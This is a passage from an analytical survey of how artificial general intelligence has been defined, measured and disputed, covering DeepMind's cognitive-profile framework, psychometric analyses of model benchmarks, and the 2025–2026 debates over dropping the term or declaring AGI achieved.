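The last two faculties on the list, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Mathematics and general knowledge don't have separate headings. The DeepMind researchers don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

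In the evaluation, testers first give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty, including some that are easy for people and hard for AI. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty and present the ten results as a profile. They don't combine the results into an overall total, so a zero for memory would remain visible.

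The framework sets no pass mark for AGI, but it does describe what some profiles would mean. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would show "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

The first of these standards is hard to meet. By definition, half the sample is below the median on any given faculty, and if the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but a typical person would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

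The DeepMind researchers published profiles only for hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. Repeating a test can also give a very different result, because a generative model's answers vary between attempts. The researchers therefore want each score to include an estimate of its uncertainty.

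The framework measures what a system accomplishes, not how, even for abilities such as "attention" and "memory" that sound like inner processes. For example, a tester might surround a simple question with irrelevant details. A system that answered correctly would pass, whether or not anything inside it resembled human attention.

The researchers think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines. Their working hypothesis is that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This can be tested. If a system did badly on attention, for example, but had no trouble with any ordinary task, attention wouldn't belong on the list.

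### Differences between people and differences between models

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, so it can leave out abilities that all people share but a machine may lack. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. For example, nearly all adults know that a cup still exists after someone shuts it in a cupboard. Psychologists would drop a question about this because it wouldn't show how adults differ, but a machine might get it wrong.

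A factor analysis of machines would have the same blind spot. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so comparing them would not reveal the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most important.

A machine can also have one ability but lack another that goes with it in people. A person who gets full marks for calculus must have been able to store new knowledge while learning it. GPT-5 gets full marks for calculus because of its training, but it can't store what a user teaches it.

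DeepMind's list is less exposed to this objection because it also draws on brain imaging and studies of patients. An injury can show that people need an ability even if healthy people hardly differ in it, though this evidence, like the imaging, is still about human brains.

Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, separates two meanings of g. It can mean a statistical pattern, in which people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, or a single mental capacity that causes this pattern. The pattern doesn't establish that such a capacity exists, just as a price index summarizes changes in thousands of prices but doesn't cause them.

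Krakauer looked for the statistical pattern in AI by treating models like people and benchmarks like intelligence tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and new ones didn't exist when the early models came out. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

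The main method was principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis. The first component, which Krakauer calls G, is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation.

| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Variation captured by G |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, without the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
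| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The 90% is far above the human figure, but much of it may reflect progress over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen and compared models by how far they were above or below the trend. This reduced the share to 77%. In a 2024 analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac had estimated the share at about 66%.

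According to Krakauer, the share fell from 92% to 77% because companies changed how they built their models. Until early 2024 they mostly used the same method, larger networks and more data, so all abilities improved together. Then they began to specialize, for instance in code or in long chains of reasoning. After September 2024 the share is only 64%, but that figure comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few for any statistical test.

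Each of the earlier periods also has only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could produce a drop of this size. The drop could also occur because the best models are approaching full marks on a benchmark. As they do, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of them, which weakens the correlations. Krakauer discusses this effect but still calls the drop "real architectural divergence", which is a stronger claim than the data can support.

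Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations left after removing G are negative, and takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing G produces negative correlations even if models make no such trade-off. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to a total, then once that total is subtracted, a model that is above average on some benchmarks must be below average on others. The average correlation among the remainders will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

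None of this tests the ten CHC abilities directly, because the core benchmarks don't cover memory storage, vision or hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues could also defend their list without claiming that machine abilities have the same structure as human ones. A checklist can be useful even if nobody has studied how the skills on it correlate, as with parking and changing lanes in a driving test.

That defense means machines need more testing than people do. Psychologists can estimate a person's working memory from a few short tests because people who do well on one of the narrow abilities tend to do well on the others. Without evidence that the same is true of machines, a tester can't assume that a model that remembers a list of words will also remember a series of pictures, and has to test each ability separately.

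### Conditions on inner organization

Some authors think that no set of scores can establish general intelligence. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that a system can cover every subject and still only imitate intelligence. They require three things:

- **Generativity:** the system forms new concepts or rules and can explain why they improve on the old ones.
- **Coordination:** it reconciles conflicting ideas and gives reasons for its conclusions.
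- **Sustaining:** it keeps a continuous identity over time and can account for changes of mind.

They illustrate generativity with Jean Piaget's studies of children. A young child who watches someone pour water from a short cup into a tall one may think there is now more water. Seeing more cups won't necessarily help. She needs a new concept, that the amount stays the same when the shape changes, and learning it reorganizes what she already knows.

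Wang and Ji argue from thought experiments. In one, a machine in an infinite library can answer any question by instantly finding a book with the correct answer. They say the machine is not intelligent, because it creates nothing. In another, a student who has memorized a textbook answers perfectly until the teacher changes a question slightly or asks for a reason. By contrast, a child who invents a rule for a ball game, persuades the other players to accept it and helps to develop it over time meets all three conditions.

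A functional definition can exclude the student, because altered questions expose the student's weakness. The library is harder to exclude because, like Searle's Chinese room, it is stipulated to give the right answers. Only a requirement about inner organization could rule it out. Wang and Ji make this explicit in their reply to functionalists, where they maintain that two systems could behave identically while only one of them understood.

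But the tests Wang and Ji propose all measure behavior. A system should invent hypotheses or game rules and justify them, reconcile contradictory evidence, keep its commitments through long conversations, and apply reasoning from one field to another. Two systems that behaved identically would get identical results. Either the tests are enough, and behavior settles the matter after all, or they aren't, and Wang and Ji haven't described any observation that would reveal the difference.

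They also call their theory falsifiable, because a system that genuinely understood without meeting the conditions would refute it. But they say these conditions separate genuine understanding from imitation, so it is hard to see how anyone could recognize such a system.

It is also unclear how much generativity Wang and Ji require. Their examples range from Newton's concept of force, which hardly any human could have invented, to the new rule in the ball game, which a chat model can easily match. In September 2025, they wrote that language models mostly recombine old material. A year later, AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an unreleased model generated the proof and that it then used Astra to formalize and verify it. To judge the unreleased model by Wang and Ji's standard,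 an examiner would have to determine whether the solution needed a new concept or only a new combination of known ones, and mathematicians can disagree about that.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu are more specific about what to look for inside a system. They don't require the system to be biological, but they treat the human brain as evidence of what works. It is the only system they accept as generally intelligent. The table includes the five components of true intelligence for which they offer criteria.

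| Condition | Evidence that a system meets it | What could remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Generativity | It invents a concept and explains why it is better | Whether the concept was in the training data |
| Coordination | It resolves a contradiction and explains how | Whether the explanation is the real reason |
| Sustaining | It keeps its commitments for months, or explains why they changed | Whether saved notes would be enough |
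| Embodied sensory fusion | It learns from its own actions and transfers what it learns between senses without retraining | Whether acting in a simulation is enough |
| Core directives | It keeps exploring without outside rewards and derives new goals from basic drives | Whether developers trained it to explore |
| Dynamic schemata (knowledge structures that it can revise) | It changes one piece of knowledge without full retraining and uses it in a new field | Whether editing an external file counts |
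| Connected specialist modules | Information in one module changes the processing in another, in both directions | Where one module ends and the next begins |
| Orchestration layer (a central controller) | It notices and corrects its own mistakes unprompted | Whether this needs a separate controller |

The first three rows are Wang and Ji's conditions, and the rest are Subasioglu and Subasioglu's. The latter ask for evidence from inside the system as well as from its behavior. Researchers would have to find the network features that seem to realize a component, then switch them off or alter them. The component counts as present if the behavior it should produce changes as expected. This would be much better evidence than a fluent answer, but it requires access to the model and interpretability methods that are still being developed.

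A system's level is the number of components it has, from zero to five. Subasioglu and Subasioglu rated four kinds of system using published descriptions, not their own experiments. Soar and LIDA, two older programs that model the organization of the mind, got level 3. Recent models for controlling robots got level 1 or 2, and the best language models got "1 at most".

Even that level may be too high by the authors' own rules. They credit language models with only partial versions of specialist modules and a central controller. But under their rules, specialist modules count only if the system has embodied senses or revisable knowledge, and a controller counts only if the system has the modules. They find that language models have neither embodied senses nor revisable knowledge, so the level should be zero.

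Subasioglu and Subasioglu admit that the language models are far more capable than Soar. They see this as support for their main point, that one system can be more capable than another without having a sounder architecture. A critic could conclude instead that their components aren't necessary for most of what people want from general intelligence. Settling this would require finding tasks at which systems without a given component keep failing, however much developers improve them in other ways. Subasioglu and Subasioglu suggest where to look for such tasks but report no experiments of this kind.

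They concede that the criteria in their research plan are behavioral, but argue that some behavior reveals structure. For example, they think a system could revise one piece of knowledge without changing the rest only if it stored the pieces separately. If so, a test of that ability is as much a test of function as any of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and a functional definition could include it.

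### When a workaround counts as an ability

Suppose a chat model writes notes on each conversation to a file. A user asks for the name of someone they both met the day before, and the model searches the file and answers correctly. Under DeepMind's framework, the model would get credit for this, because the framework evaluates a system together with its built-in tools. Subasioglu and Subasioglu would not give it credit, because the file changes what information the model can access but not how its knowledge is organized.

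Hendrycks and colleagues take a position in between. The question about yesterday's meeting is one of their examples, and a grader who looked only at the answer would award the points. But they describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. One is putting everything the model needs to remember into a very long prompt, which uses working memory in place of storage. Another is having it search a database because it can't reliably recall facts or keep its own experiences. They would prefer a component that continually adjusts the model as it learns.

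Such support can greatly affect a model's score. According to AGI Society, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This comparison doesn't test memory over days.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to workarounds partly for practical reasons. They say long prompts are expensive, can overload a model's attention and don't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. A tester can check these claims about performance by extending the test. The tester could ask about a meeting three months ago, request the gist of a film they watched together, or see whether the model still follows a correction that nobody has repeated since. If the system with the file failed, it would lose points for what it couldn't do, but if it passed everything, a grader could withhold the points only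 by adding a rule about how memory has to work.

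## 2025 to 2026: Arguments for dropping or replacing the word

Some researchers try to repair the definition of AGI, for example by deciding whether a file of notes counts as memory. Others would rather drop the word. Some of them think it doesn't refer to any real property, some think it harms research and public debate, and some think it was once useful but no longer is. A person can accept any one of these complaints and reject the others, since a word that refers to a real property can still do harm.

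### Can anything be good at everything?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence* and later asked people to stop using the phrase. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) first considers the most literal reading, an AI that can do everything. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out if "everything" means solving every possible problem in a fixed time.

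Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method does better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Suppose a program sees the digits 0101 and has to guess the next one. If the two possible continuations, 01010 and 01011, count equally, a program that always continues the pattern will be right half the time, and so will one that always breaks it.

But the problems people care about aren't drawn evenly from all possible problems. Most of them have patterns, so a program that looks for patterns will do better on them than one that doesn't. The theorem therefore refutes only a definition that covers every possible problem equally. The definitions from OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues cover only things people do.

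Togelius next considers defining AGI as a system that is good at roughly the kind of thinking people are good at. He asks whether tying shoelaces or being a good friend counts as thinking, and how much training or prompting the system may have first. The most defensible version he can find is an AI that does, say, 90% of economically important non-physical tasks, given only a simple prompt or a single example, and matches an average professional in speed, cost and quality.

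He rejects this too because, as with OpenAI's charter, the important tasks keep changing. Monks copied books by hand until the printing press, and typesetting was a job until desktop publishing. He writes that, taken literally, the definition implies civilization has already reached AGI several times. That goes too far, because although machines have taken over much of the work people did in 1800, no single machine did it, and the definition requires one system that can do nearly all of the tasks.

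A tester could use the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. Togelius objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later, and he had expected the concept to last longer. Yet economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise periodically, and nobody concludes that inflation is undefinable. His objection is more convincing against a definition that includes all future tasks, since testers would have to wait decades for a result. A compromise would be to test the system on jobs that appear in the first five years after its release.

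### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Angshul Majumdar tries to prove a similar point mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*. He treats being an AGI as a relation, more like "taller than" than like "made of iron", and writes it as:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the agent, T is the set of tasks, and μ is how likely each task is to come up. Π is the scoring rule, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. To qualify, an agent must meet nine conditions: breadth, quick adaptation, transfer from earlier tasks, the ability to combine tasks, robustness, autonomy, good use of tools, accurate confidence in its own success, and obedience to constraints.

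The breadth condition is:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The agent must reach the pass mark θ on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If θ is 0.7 and δ is 0.05, it must score at least 0.7 on at least 95% of the tasks.

Majumdar's main theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he picks a task the agent does well and one it does badly. The first mix consists entirely of the task it does well, and the second entirely of the task it does badly. He then sets the pass mark between the two scores, so the agent passes on the first mix and fails on the second.

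The proof shows less than it seems to, because it uses a mix containing a single task, which is the opposite of general. By the same construction, a chess engine would meet the breadth condition if every task were chess. A change in the verdict is more informative when it occurs between two broad mixes that reasonable people might choose, as it can under OpenAI's charter if an assessor counts pay instead of jobs. The proof also doesn't cover some of the nine conditions. Transfer, for instance, requires an agent to do better after practice on other tasks, and an agent that doesn't learn can't meet that condition at any pass mark.

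Another theorem, on fragility, doesn't support the abstract's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being an AGI, because it assumes a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. For example, an agent might fail on 1% of tasks when the breadth condition tolerates 5%. If a tester replaces 1% of the mix with a task that the agent always fails, its failure rate rises to about 2% and it still qualifies. Replacing 5% raises the rate to about 6%, and it no longer qualifies. The final step of a similar proof about robustness holds only if the tolerance is zero.

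Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can always tell whether another program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem concerns programs in general, including those that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents work within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each task has a time limit, a checker can run the agent on all of them and count the passes. If the list is too long to run in full, testers can estimate the pass rate from a random sample.

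*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that a claim to AGI is undefined, not false, until someone specifies the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and that forecasts of AGI's arrival are category errors unless they do the same. Specifying these things is good advice, but a word can need a comparison and still be meaningful. People find "tall" useful even though a tall jockey may be a short basketball player.

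### LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known exchange on whether general intelligence exists took place in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him arguing that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. He said they are good at dealing with one another and at some physical tasks, but other animals beat them at some things and computers beat them at chess. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he attributed the chess result to memory, since a person can't store and search enough possible moves. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* notes that LeCun's team at Meta had already switched from "AGI" to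 "advanced machine intelligence".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he regards brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines (idealized computers) that could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also drew the opposite lesson from chess, impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

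LeCun and Hassabis use different standards, and neither helps much in sorting AI systems. No finite system could handle every possible problem, so a person and a chess program both fail LeCun's standard. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because even a 1980s home computer could compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory and time. The useful comparison is between what systems can learn with the memory and time they actually have. Nothing either man said conflicts with the fact that a person can learn to cook, drive and keep accounts in a few years, while Deep Blue could never have learned any of them.

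LeCun's chess example also fits his argument poorly, because people can easily imagine playing as well as a computer and know they can't. Hassabis has a better case with the invention of chess, although a point Togelius makes could serve as a reply. People have built a world where they mostly face problems they can handle, so it isn't surprising that their games suit them.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

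Two months later LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in a paper that proposes a replacement term, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that, whatever a brain could compute in theory, people have limited memory, time and attention, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

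They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks immediately or only to learn them, and by which tasks count. The table sorts some of the main definitions this way and fills the empty places with descriptions.

| Which tasks | Must do them | Must be able to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's idealized learner |
| Anything important | A system that already does every useful task | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
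| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter | A system that could learn any paid job |

Goldfeder and colleagues think a good definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that no existing definition meets all three criteria. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite agent could do well in every computable environment. They consider the definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because both treat human abilities as general. They say OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

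Some of these verdicts are harsh. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, so the definition works even if no agent does well everywhere. The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" means "without exception", which it rarely does in ordinary English; a general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about semantics, and reply that the wrong name for a field's final goal can mislead researchers into copying humans. That is a good reason to avoid "human-like", but it gives little reason to avoid "general".

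Their own term, superhuman adaptable intelligence, refers to an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills.

The emphasis on adapting comes from an argument for specialization. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task will usually outperform one that handles many. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at each of them, if the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well partly because DeepMind designed and trained it only for that task. This reasoning is behind the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it were divided into specialized parts, as some large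 models already are. Such a system would qualify as AGI under a functional definition, as would Miessler's 319 models.

The replacement also keeps most of the generality it was supposed to avoid. An AI that could learn to beat people at *any* task they can do would be at least as general as most definitions of AGI require. The abstract is narrower and covers only the *important* things people can do. A system that could learn every profession but not juggling would meet only the abstract's version.

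"Useful" also needs a definition. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement but leave the choice to others, so the disputes over "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter would start again. As with Chollet's formula, a tester would also have to choose and weight the tasks. But speed alone doesn't correct for prior knowledge, as his formula does, so it would favor a system already trained on similar tasks.

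Goldfeder and colleagues also connect their new term to a research program. They think adaptability favors self-supervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabeled data, and world models, which let it simulate the results of its actions before it acts. LeCun has promoted both for years. Goldfeder and colleagues stress that their definition doesn't require any particular design.

### The case that the word does harm

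*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues against making AGI the field's guiding aim, but leaves open whether general intelligence exists. It lists six traps and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse. The sixteen co-authors include Ringer, who had criticized the "Sparks" paper.

| Trap | What goes wrong | An example they give |
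|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they have the same goal | News stories that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Researchers who describe a model as having "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present a choice of values as purely technical | Definitions of "universal intelligence" |
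| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck determine the goal | The pursuit of top benchmark scores |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for | Systems advertised as able to learn and act in any environment |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say | Claims that AI can replace experts, made without asking the experts |

Of these, generality debt is the most specific to AGI. Nobody can specify the normal operating conditions of a machine meant to do anything, so engineers can't test it the way they test a bridge, under the loads it will carry. The developer saves effort by not choosing a use, and someone else has to find out later where the machine fails.

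Several of the other traps don't depend on the word. Researchers would chase benchmark scores even without it, because high scores bring money and reputation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept this, since they argue only that AGI aggravates existing problems. But they support this claim with examples rather than by comparing research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so it is hard to tell how much harm the word adds.

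They also point out that people disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, yet they don't want to abandon either concept. They think disagreement can even be useful if people recognize it as a conflict of values. Their complaint about AGI must therefore be that the term hides the disagreement. This is plausible when a headline uses the term, but less so when Morris and colleagues do, since they began by comparing nine definitions.

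Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Morris and colleagues credit for this and consider whether better definitions would be enough. They can't rule that out, but they think a single unifying goal conflicts with the field's need for many specific ones, and that the word's cultural associations would feed hype however carefully researchers defined it. If the field wants one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, but a company would find it harder to claim to have achieved it.

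Togelius calls the word "AGI" lazy because it lets people avoid saying which abilities they mean and what those abilities would change. He also calls it misleading, because a forecast of AGI makes one listener think of robots and another of a godlike being, while the speaker may only mean a language model that writes good code and persuasive essays. The word also suggests a single event that divides history into before and after. These objections don't depend on his stronger claim that AGI is undefinable, since a precise definition would mislead just as much if listeners had a different one in mind.

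Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that technology executives benefit from the confusion, because the promise of future abundance brings them private and public money and helps them avoid accountability. The investor Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" when he appeared with President Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a huge data-center project. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has suggested that people needn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change.

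Schmidt's remark is the better example, because in it he weighs a benefit nobody can specify against a harm people can measure. Hanna and Bender have less evidence for their claim that promises of AGI also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House had just passed and the Senate later removed. Legislators might have voted the same way after hearing only about "advanced AI" or competition with China. A word can also have a clear meaning even if the people who use it most stand to gain from it.

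### A word that worked from a distance

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has a friendlier view of the word's past. In a 2026 essay, she compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas with no single point at the center. From far away, people could point at the cloud and others would know which direction they meant. This was the case in the early 2000s, when AI systems recognized zip codes or filtered spam and none came close to any definition of AGI.

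Toner argues that today's systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others. This might not have mattered if AI had progressed evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, because one system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it may meet some definitions long before others. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when the first ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier AI was not.

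Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar history in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the term AGI exists mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", rather than because it describes an essential end state of intelligence. People complained that a program could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else, so they asked for one that could do everything. Pre-training, in which a language model gets better at almost everything as it learns from more text, then made that seem like the natural goal.

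Sutskever thinks this overshot the target, since by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn on the job. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever agreed when Patel suggested that this meant a mind that can *learn* every job, rather than one that can already *do* every job. His remark about humans therefore depends on a definition that requires skills already acquired. Under Chollet's definition, which is about learning, humans are the standard example of general intelligence.

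People adopted the term "AGI" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI, so it becomes less informative when that contrast weakens. But the contrast still exists. Banks still use programs that only detect card fraud, and a buyer may want to know whether a product is that kind of program or a model that can do other work.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. Now he notices what is missing, such as the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. A critic could accuse him of raising the standard, but his idea of AGI could equally have been vague until he had such models to use.

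Toner wants people to name what they care about. Someone who predicts a turning point could specify AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration. A single date for AGI would hide the fact that these could arrive years apart and not in this order. Someone who only means that progress has a long way to go could speak of AI far more capable than today's, or of superintelligence, which she considers distant enough to be a useful direction.

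Todd also recommends more precise terms and lists several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An "Automated Coder", for example, can replace the entire software engineering staff of a project to build AGI. A company could check this fairly directly by seeing whether it still needed its engineers. But another term on the list means an AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", which is a demanding definition of AGI under a new name. Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that people can interpret such phrases in massively different ways.

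### In defense of a vague word

Toner accepts that love, justice and freedom are useful concepts even though they are fuzzy, so a defender of the term AGI doesn't need to supply an exact boundary. One defender, Irving, compared the situation in June 2026 to driving from Paris to the Alps. The edge of the mountains blurs only as the driver gets close, and the driver can't name the meter at which they begin. The road signs to the Alps are still right, and nobody will dispute that a driver at the top of Mont Blanc has arrived.

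If AGI is like the Alps, the present dispute is about where the border lies, and further progress will end it. This seems right for definitions that differ mainly in how much a system must be able to do, because a capable enough system would meet them all. It doesn't work for definitions that require consciousness or a certain internal organization, because a system could keep improving at every task without getting any closer to meeting them. Toner could also accept the comparison and reply that "Are we there yet?" is a poor question to plan around when we are near the border.

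A vague word can also mark a real difference in aims. A company trying to build one system for nearly all intellectual work will spend its money differently from one that makes software for reading X-rays, and will create different risks. "AGI company" conveys this difference without defining when a system counts as AGI, much as "she wants to go into politics" is informative even if she hasn't chosen an office. Critics such as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also need a name for the aim, if only to argue against it.

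Todd prefers precise terms but gives a reason for keeping the human level as a reference point. He argues that an AI with narrower abilities than people will remain a tool that makes them more productive. An AI that can do almost everything people can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species, and could bring explosive economic growth or leave humans without power. If that is right, something important changes near human-level ability, even if the line is blurry. But Todd also thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, so these changes might begin while the system was still well short of AGI by most definitions.

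### How much the wording matters

Vagueness does more harm when someone has to give a date. In autumn 2023, a large survey asked researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues about two very similar milestones. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

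The 69-year gap is odd in both size and direction. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both forecasts are now out of date, because they predate the models of the following three years, but they still show the effect of wording. Neither question relied on the term AGI, and each described its milestone in a full sentence, yet the answers were decades apart. Replacing AGI with an explicit description therefore does not guarantee consistent forecasts.

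The blogger nablatheta ran more recent polls of the US public through an online service. The results, reported in *My hobby*, show a smaller effect. 6% of respondents thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, compared with 12% for AI that recursively improves itself. In mid-2025, 25% thought AI matching a description of superhuman AI would someday be possible, and about half a year later 35% did. *My hobby* presents this as a question about AGI, although the description was of superhuman AI.

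Many people don't know what the abbreviation stands for. In December 2024 nablatheta asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and 63% knew. The wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". With so few people, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower, even if the sample was random.

Todd estimates, without giving a source, that about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference and 10% of the public know what AGI stands for. After asking some people on the street, nablatheta expected the public's share to round down to zero. A person can also know what the letters stand for without having any definition in mind, or know the idea under another name. A new term would therefore replace one that most of the public never learned, and the people who would have to change their habits are mostly those who already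 argue about what AGI means.

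## 2026: Claims that AGI has arrived

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, made the first prominent claim of 2026 in a January essay, *2026: This is AGI*. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, who wrote it, defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which they called a functional definition. They thought a model needed knowledge, which it gets from pre-training, and the ability to reason with that knowledge, which it does by computing for longer before it answers. They thought it also had to keep trying over a long job until something worked, which coding agents had only just begun to do.

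Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, which don't show who is good at the work. It switches to recordings of conference talks, looks for speakers whose audiences respond, checks who might be ready to change jobs, and drafts an email to the best candidate. The whole task takes 31 minutes.

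An agent that changes its method when the first one fails does something a search engine can't. But the definition doesn't specify how wide a range of tasks a system must handle or how well it must do them. A rat that finds its way out of a maze has figured something out, and a recruiter would want to know how often the agent's candidates turn out well. Sequoia conceded that such a loose definition wouldn't settle any philosophical debates. The essay was mostly advice to founders about what they could now build.

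### The *Nature* commentary and its critics

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the academic case in February that it does. *Nature* had invited the commentary, which grew out of a year of discussions among four faculty members at the University of California, San Diego, according to Johnson's account for the university. Chen and colleagues' evidence includes the results of the Turing tests that Jones and Bergen ran on the same campus.

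Much of their argument is that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, resemblance to people or superintelligence, since no individual person is perfect or masters everything. They require only enough breadth and depth. This answers some bad objections to calling a model general, but the standard must still exclude some systems, and people who agree that those four things aren't required can disagree about how reliable a system must be.

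Quattrociocchi and colleagues disputed the evidence, arguing that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or very similar material, and that the models then do worse in settings that differ only modestly from the test. They also cited an economic forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The forecast is weak evidence about ability because it also depends on how quickly companies adopt the technology.

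Their other argument was that different processes can produce the same behavior. Pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs that show people from those that don't, even when the photographs are new to them, and nobody concludes that they reason about people. In an experiment on news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as human evaluators. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

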